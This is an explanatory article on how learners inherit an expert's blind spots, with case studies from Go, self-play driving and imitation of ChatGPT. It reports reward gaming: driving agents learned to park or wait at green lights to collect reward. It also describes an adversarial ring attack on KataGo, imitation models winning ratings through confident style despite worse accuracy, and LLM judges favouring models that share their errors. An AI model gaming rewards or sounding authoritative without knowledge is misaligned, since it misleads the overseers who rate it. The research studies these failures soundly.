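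Two games later, the same human-trained network may have hurt AlphaGo. Lee's 78th move, which AlphaGo had also rated a 1-in-10,000 choice, turned around the only game he won. A search that spends most of its time on moves people usually make can easily miss a strong but rare reply.

### Driving without demonstrations

The evidence from driving is more mixed. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driver in Gigaflow, a simulator in which a single network controls up to 150 road users at once. Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The weights vary randomly, so some drivers are cautious and others reckless, and no driver can see another's weights. Training covered 1.6 billion km and used no recordings of human driving.

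In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner of the same name with a much simpler reward, the share of the route it completed. A collision ended the attempt, and lesser offences such as speeding reduced the reward. The planner learned among scripted traffic rather than copies of itself.

The table compares these planners with hand-coded ones and with planners trained on demonstrations. All receive exact descriptions of the scene instead of camera images. Longest6 consists of long routes in CARLA, and its second version has faster traffic. Val14 uses 1,118 short scenes based on real driving logs, and in these results the traffic reacts to the planner.

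| Benchmark | Hand-coded planner | Planner trained on demonstrations | Planner trained without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 | 83 | – | Gigaflow: 92 |
| Longest6 v2 | PDM-Lite: 73 | PlanT, a copy of PDM-Lite: 62 | CaRL: 64 |
| Val14 | PDM-Closed: 92.1 | Diffusion Planner, a copy of people: 82.7 | CaRL: 90.6; Gigaflow: 93.8 |

Only Longest6 v2 includes a copy of the hand-coded expert. CaRL beat that copy by 2 points, about as much as CaRL's own training runs vary, and neither scored as high as PDM-Lite, the expert that LEAD later redesigned. PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage here because its input from the simulator identifies the upcoming dangerous scenario, and it has special rules for some of these scenarios.

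The planners also differed in their rate of penalties for driving too slowly, which was 7.67 for PDM-Lite, 3.18 for PlanT and 1.71 for CaRL. PlanT, which copies PDM-Lite, may have inherited part of its slowness, but the researchers would have to train PlanT on a faster expert to find out.

The Gigaflow driver beat the hand-coded planners on both benchmarks where it appears, though by less than 2 points on Val14. It also needed an enormous amount of training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results with other software, but the resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

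### A planner that can't change lanes

PDM-Closed, which won a planning competition in 2023, is a clearer example of an expert with a blind spot. It considers 15 plans that follow the lane at different speeds, and it can't change lanes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) compared it with a self-play driver on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 busy ones, which were selected for features such as crossing paths and necessary lane changes or turns. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the other cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance.

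| Planner | Busy scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 63.7 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| PDM-Closed, with self-play as backup | 48.5 | 65.8 |

The self-play driver did much better in situations where following the lane was not enough, and slightly worse in others. It also drove less comfortably, because its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

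The combined planner lets PDM-Closed drive unless all 15 of its plans score zero. The self-play policy then proposes several actions, and the combined planner takes the one that scores best in a short simulation. Under a similar arrangement, the delivery robot would follow the program in an open corridor and switch to a learned policy when the corridor is blocked. A developer who knows an expert's blind spot can therefore keep using the expert in other situations.

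### Rewards built from driving rules

Some driving rewards use a rule-based planner to calculate the desired speed, position and direction at each moment. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this limits the learner, because the reward treats the planner's decisions as the best possible. They compared their own reward with a popular one of this kind, from a driving agent called Roach.

| Reward | Driving score, batch size 256 | Driving score, batch size 1,024 |
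|---|---|---|
| Roach, based on driving rules | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, based on route completion | 21 | 38 |

On many routes, the Roach agent trained with the larger batch learned not to drive at all, since a parked car still collects reward for its position and direction. In other runs, agents waited at green lights because standing still at a red light earns the full reward for correct speed, and the light would soon turn red again. A planner that follows the same rules does neither, so the agents did not inherit these errors from it. The errors came from how the reward added up, as with the pacing robot in the section on scoring.

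The best scores with the two rewards were 34 and 38, a small difference given how much the runs varied. CaRL reached 64 only after training on 30 times as much experience, which its reward made possible. The experiment therefore shows that the rule-based reward hindered large-scale training, but not that scores with that reward had reached a limit set by the planner's mistakes.

### KataGo's blind spot

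Tesauro warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program trained by self-play may keep to a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only there. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice force a program into many kinds of position.

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and became far stronger than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat this opponent. Its best-known attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

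People can use the attack too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

KataGo's reward was correct, since losing the ring usually loses the game. But both sides in its self-play had the same blind spot, so neither was likely to exploit it. A human teacher could have helped, because a competent player can see by counting that the ring is running out of room. An agent trained without an expert may therefore fail to learn something that most experts know.

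KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and other researchers, again including Wang and Gleave, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different network design, a vision transformer | 78% |

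Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none stopped the new attackers, most of which found other versions of the ring. The new network design also failed, so the old design can't be the whole cause. These results date from 2024 and don't cover later versions of KataGo.

### Overfitting to familiar opponents

Self-play drivers have a similar problem. The driver that Distelzweig and colleagues trained caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that follow the simple distance-keeping rule, and that rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. Gigaflow's figure of more than 3 million km between incidents also comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of its own policy, all set to drive carefully. The variety of drivers in Gigaflow's training should help against overfitting, and its good scores in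 other simulators suggest that it does.

Training only against a fixed opponent can produce a weaker agent than training that includes self-play. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent practised only against a baseline program, while another with the same configuration also used self-play. On average, the first beat the baseline 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the self-play agent 14.3 to 0.7. The baseline's limited play determined which situations the first agent learned to handle, even though the baseline didn't supply actions for it to copy.

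### Tasks that need human examples

Backgammon and Go have rules that determine the winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Few tasks offer both a correct reward and unlimited practice. In financial trading, Tesauro's example, a learner may have only a fixed amount of historical data. Other tasks, such as conversation, lack a correct reward.

In other tasks, acting like a person is part of the goal. A driving agent has to be predictable to the people around it, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents trained only to maximise reward may fail to coordinate with them safely. Distelzweig and colleagues measured realism on the busy scenes. Recordings of real traffic scored 0.80, a model trained to copy people 0.74, and the self-play driver 0.64. A traffic simulator even needs to reproduce people's mistakes, because a car tested in it will encounter them on the road.

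A small amount of human data can also make up for limited practice. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often self-play drivers caused collisions in rule-based traffic.

| Maps used for self-play | No human data | 30 minutes of human driving | 3 hours of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |

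Half an hour of human driving data helped the agents more than three hours did. Training on more maps helped most, and agents trained on 50,000 maps without human data caused collisions in only 3.8% of scenes.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that an imitation penalty ties the agent to recorded driving and keeps it from freely exploring other behavior. The trade-off is the same as with a KL anchor, except that the developer also has to decide which human driving habits other drivers rely on and which are mistakes.

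## Why performance scores hide an inherited bias, and what reveals it

Average scores are a poor way to notice an expert's habits, and a developer can't decide which habits are mistakes until someone notices them. An average combines different faults into one number, and small tests miss rare situations. The expert often influences which cases are in the test, and the score itself may rest on the expert's assumptions.

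### Different faults with the same average

A perfect copy of the delivery program waits whenever something blocks the corridor, and its average return is −11.00. Now take a robot that uses the side door when it should but wastes one step in every round, perhaps by starting late. Its average return is

$$0.98 \times (-11) + 0.02 \times (-13) = -10.78 - 0.26 = -11.04.$$

The copy's average return is 0.04 higher than the slow robot's, although the copy fails one delivery in fifty and the slow robot never fails. More testing would not correct this ranking. The copy's return varies so much between rounds (standard deviation 7) that a developer would need about 120,000 rounds to be confident of the difference, and would then choose the copy.

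CARLA's driving score mixes faults less obviously, because it multiplies route completion by the penalties for infractions. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) point out in *PlanT 2.0* that a driver with a constant rate of infractions can therefore lower its score by driving farther. Suppose every quarter of a route brings an infraction that multiplies the score by 0.6. A driver that stops halfway gets $0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 18\%$, while one that finishes the route gets $0.6^4 = 13\%$.

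The planner PlanT 2.0 learned by copying the hand-coded expert PDM-Lite. On the Longest6 v2 routes it scored 74.7, slightly more than the expert's 73. The researchers still found several serious faults that came from the expert's data, which the score did not reveal. Equal scores can also hide differences between experts. PDM-Lite and LEAD had equal scores, but their students performed very differently on long routes.

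### Rare situations in small tests

If 2% of rounds have a blocked corridor, the probability that a test includes none of them is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$ for 20 rounds and 0.13 for 100 rounds. It takes 149 rounds to bring that probability below 5%.

A 20-round test also never gives a result near the copy's true average of −11.00. Without a blocked round, the average is −10, which is better than the best possible policy's long-run average. With one blocked round, it is −12.5. A developer who gets −12.5 may suspect a fluke and repeat the test, and the second result will probably be −10.

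An expert's blind spots are more likely in rare situations than in common ones, because its author would probably have noticed a daily failure. Even 100 successful deliveries in a row don't rule out a failure rate of about 3%.

### Test cases that depend on the expert

Developers often take test cases from the expert's recordings. If the developer of the delivery robot removes the rounds in which the program failed, because they contain no successful delivery to compare with, the test loses every blocked round. The copy then averages −10 and the slow robot −11, no matter how large the test is.

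PlanT 2.0's training data had a similar gap. It included only successful drives, so it had no examples of what to do just before or after a collision. A test on held-out drives from the same dataset would have had the same gap. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the resulting fault by letting the planner control the car. After a crash, it often kept accelerating and hit something else. In CARLA, this can even raise the score, because the car may push its way out and complete more of the route.

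### When agreement counts as quality

Suppose the developer measures how often the robot does what the program would do. The copy agrees with the program on 100% of steps. The best possible policy agrees on 99.4% and differs only on the steps that save the blocked deliveries, so any improvement on the program's choices counts as an error.

A human rater can make a similar mistake by judging answers on their resemblance to a good expert's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 70 online workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

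The researchers also tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had asked a search engine. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size | Before imitation | After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

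ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on varied conversations made the models less accurate, while training on the kind of question in the test helped.

The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Workers without specialist knowledge or much time could easily take such answers for correct ones. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 showed the same trends.

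The workers also saw no programming questions, because the researchers had removed prompts that the workers couldn't judge reliably. Separate tests showed that imitation hadn't improved programming performance either.

At least some of the imitators' factual errors can't have been copied from ChatGPT, because it answered more questions correctly than they did. The models copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that style earned them higher ratings. Gudibande and colleagues note that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions during training, which could exaggerate its lead but wouldn't explain why the imitators did worse than before the imitation training. The study covers small models from 2023 and simple training methods, so it doesn't show that imitation fails in general.

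Later work found a related problem when language models do the judging. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models decide whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes it did. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% against 41%.

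More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge more closely, which could explain part of this. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. So a developer can't avoid the bias just by choosing a judge other than the model under test.

### Two worlds that look the same without labels

Choosing the most accurate supervisor isn't a safe rule either, because a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine what the student inherits. Li and Cai proved this for linear learners. They also constructed a case where a developer can't work out what to do even with unlimited unlabelled data.

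Each example has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Two supervisors label the examples by these formulas:

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. A student of the first supervisor therefore learns $2u + z$, and a student of the second learns $-2u + z$. In world A the correct answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, and in world B it is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$. A developer without the correct answers sees identical examples, labels and trained students in both worlds.

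In world A, the first supervisor's error is $1.5u + z$. The features are independent, so the average squared error is $1.5^2 + 1^2 = 3.25$. The supervisor's student is also missing $v$, which adds 1 to the average squared error. The other errors are calculated the same way.

| | Squared error in world A | Squared error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
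| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the developer has only the first supervisor, they should use it directly in world A, where training a student increases the error, and train the student in world B. With both supervisors, the best student learns from a weighted average of their labels, with a weight of 5/8 on the first supervisor in world A and 3/8 in world B. Each weighting gives an error of 2 in the world it suits and 3 in the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case error the developer can achieve without correct labels.

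Both supervisors also include $z$, which is unrelated to the correct answer. Comparing them can't expose it because it is identical in both. Any weighted average of the two contains all of $z$, which adds 1 to the student's error.

A few independently checked labels reveal which of the two worlds is the real one. The correct answers in the two worlds always have opposite signs, so one accurate label is enough. If each checked label has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, 20 labels identify the right world about 99% of the time.

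More generally, the developer only has to estimate how the correct answers relate to the differences between the candidate students. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ checked labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{V^2 (m-1)}{n},$$

where $V^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. With three supervisors, $V^2 = 1$ and 100 labels, this is 0.02. The number of features that the student uses doesn't enter the formula.

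These results hold for squared error and for students all trained by the same linear method with fixed settings. The theory doesn't cover full training of a neural network or an agent whose actions change what it sees next, and Li and Cai's experiments use only artificial data. Checked labels also have to cover the situations that matter, and a small random sample can miss the rare ones.

### Scores for each kind of situation

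The simplest way to find a hidden fault is to report scores separately for each kind of situation. The copy then scores −10 in an open corridor and −60 in a blocked one, while the slow robot scores −11 and −13.

The driving benchmark Bench2Drive has five short routes for each of 44 scenarios, so researchers can see which scenarios a model fails in. PlanT 2.0 succeeded on 83.8% of routes. Many of its failures were in scenarios where the car has to go around a construction site, an accident or a parked vehicle, so Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at obstacles.

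With only five routes, though, a planner that fails a scenario 20% of the time still passes all five about a third of the time. Separate scores also help only if someone has thought of the right categories. A learner can't inherit an error that the expert doesn't have, so the developer needs the expert's score in the same category to tell whether an error could be inherited.

### Changing one input at a time

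Another test changes only one detail of a situation and checks whether the agent's response changes sensibly. This is hard to do with camera images, but PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects with their positions, plus a simple map, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or delete a single object.

- They moved a construction site to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road. The planner still swerved as if it were in the car's own lane. When they left the warning sign in place but removed the cones behind it, the planner didn't react at all.
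- They placed the car closer and closer to an obstacle. The planner kept to the usual gentle lane change, which at short range led into the obstacle. PDM-Lite always changes lanes in much the same way, so the data contained few alternatives.
- They rotated the car as if it had begun to overtake, with traffic approaching in the other lane. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving in all four scenarios tested. PDM-Lite turns out only when the road is clear, so the planner had apparently learned that a turned car means a clear road.
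- They moved the car towards a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. The planner slowed down at first, but at less than 6 metres it planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have hit the vehicle.

Waiting for a clear road is reasonable, but the expert did it so consistently that the student could rely on a cue that works only in the usual conditions. PDM-Lite doesn't make most of these errors, so the student didn't inherit them. They come from the expert's rigid habits and the simulator's small range of obstacles.

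In a case closer to inheritance, the student copies PDM-Lite's habit of passing very near to obstacles. This is safe for PDM-Lite because it has exact positions, but the student is less precise and sometimes scrapes the obstacle.

Gerstenecker and colleagues identified these causes by examining the data and the expert. They recommend more varied demonstrations but leave training on them to later work, so the causes are plausible but unproven. The tests also took place in simulation, and changing an input can expose only faults the tester thinks to look for.

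A useful change for the delivery robot would be to block the corridor and relabel the doorway on its map as an open passage. If the robot then goes through the same gap, it was avoiding that route because of the doorway rather than the extra distance.

### Second opinions and shared errors

A developer can also compare the learner with an expert built in a different way. For example, the developer might run an ordinary path planner without the doorway rule alongside the copied robot for a thousand rounds. If their choices differ in about 20 rounds, all with a blocked corridor, the developer only has to examine those 20. The comparison doesn't show which of the two is right, so the developer still has to work that out.

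Total scores aren't enough to reveal an inherited bias. On Bench2Drive, PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 92.4 and Think2Drive, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, had 91.9, but they may fail on the same routes or on entirely different ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because Think2Drive's developers haven't released the model.

Nor does a second expert help with an error that both experts make, like the $z$ in Li and Cai's example. It is therefore useful to measure how many errors two models share. Simple agreement exaggerates this, because two good models agree mostly by being right. An earlier measure called error consistency corrects for it:

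$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose an expert and its student each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 70 of their 100 errors are on the same questions. They are then both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, compared with 82% by chance, so $k = 0.12/0.18 \approx 0.67$. Independent models would share about 10 errors, and $k$ would be 0.

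Goel and colleagues extended this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Their version, CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. They applied it to 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, using the weak-to-strong training that Burns and colleagues introduced. Students improved more when their mistakes were initially less similar to their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

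The researchers also trained each strong model on correct labels to see what it could learn. On questions that this version got right and the weak supervisor got wrong, the supervisor's student was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most, but not all, of the supervisor's avoidable errors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the version trained on correct labels got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also picked up some of the supervisor's knowledge.

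In a comparison of 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may have changed. If it still holds, checking a model's answers against another company's model is a weaker test than it appears.

CAPA has limits as a test for inheritance. Goel and colleagues used it only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that their correlations don't establish causation. A student and its teacher may share errors because both were pretrained on the same text. CAPA also needs an answer key, and if the expert wrote the key, the expert's errors count as correct answers.

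### An opponent that looks for failures

A developer can reward a second program for finding situations where the agent fails, rather than wait for rare situations to occur. In the delivery building, a program that chose where to put obstacles would soon block the corridor every time, and the copied robot would fail every round instead of one in fifty. Training an opponent this way exposed KataGo's weakness against ring attacks.

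However, the opponent may also block both routes, which defeats any robot. A better reward for the opponent is the difference between the robot's return and a reference policy's return. This difference is 48 when only the corridor is blocked and zero when both routes are blocked, but the reference policy has to be able to use the door.

An opponent's success doesn't show how often a failure would happen in normal use, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove there are no failures. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, most driving research of this kind also doesn't investigate why a model failed, only how to make it fail.

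### Outcomes that the expert didn't label

The tests so far work only if someone can recognise a better answer. If the expert's judgement is the usual standard, a developer may have to look for an outcome that doesn't depend on the expert.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. Black patients and patients with low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure. A network trained to reproduce the grades would probably miss whatever they leave out.

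Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues trained a network on patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 for validation. They then measured how much of the racial difference in pain remained among knees of equal severity. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

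The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade left out. Leskovec attributes the omission to the scale's origin in the 1950s, when its developers worked with a population that wasn't very diverse. The network still relied partly on radiologists' knowledge, since the training also tuned it to predict 19 features of the kind they look for.

The pain network's result shows that the grade misses something that predicts pain, but not that all of it is damage to the knee. Leskovec concludes that the pain is in the knee, because the network was given only X-rays. But Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained networks on X-rays from the same collection to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and got surprisingly accurate results. Knees don't show whether a patient eats beans, so those networks must have used other patterns in the data. The pain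 network may have done the same to some extent.

One check is to cover the relevant part of the image and see whether the network still succeeds. *Mask of Truth* (2025) did this with several kinds of medical image. On chest X-rays, it found strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions. For the eye disease glaucoma, it found no sign of this shortcut in the performance scores, but the researchers warn that a network can use the right region and still rely on the wrong feature there.

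### Two experts that differ in one fault

Each of these tests can find an error, but none proves that the learner got it from the expert. To prove that, a developer has to train the same learner on two experts that differ in one known fault. For the delivery robot, the developer deletes the doorway rule from a second version of the program and records both versions in the same rounds. The developer then trains two identical networks, one on each version's recordings, and tests both in blocked rounds.

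- If only the copy of the original program waits, it inherited the error.
- If both copies wait, something else is responsible, such as too few blocked rounds in the recordings.
- If neither waits, the learner dropped the error.

The developer can then train both copies further on the task's reward. If the difference between them persists, that form of training does not correct the error.

Average return would be a poor measure even here, because the copies differ by 0.96 per round on average and it takes more than 200 ordinary rounds to distinguish that difference from chance. In blocked rounds, they differ by 48 every time. The developer should also repeat the training with different random starting weights, since two networks can differ by luck.

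The number of examples could also affect the results, because in each blocked round the original program supplies 60 and the corrected one only 12. Training a third copy on the original recordings, with each wait cut to 12 steps, would show whether this difference matters.

Earlier comparisons changed too much at once to serve as this control. LEAD differs from PDM-Lite in what it reacts to and how cautiously it drives, and the matched copies in *PIRLNav* learned from experts that searched in completely different ways. These studies show that the choice of expert matters, but their results can't be traced to a single fault.

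Researchers can test for inheritance by adding a fault to a human expert's labels, since they can't remove one from the expert. With the knee X-rays, they could lower the grade by one for every knee with a particular kind of bone spur, then train one network on the altered grades and another on the originals. If only the first network underrates those knees, it has inherited the added fault. People's real faults are probably less regular than an artificial one, so a learner may pick them up less completely.
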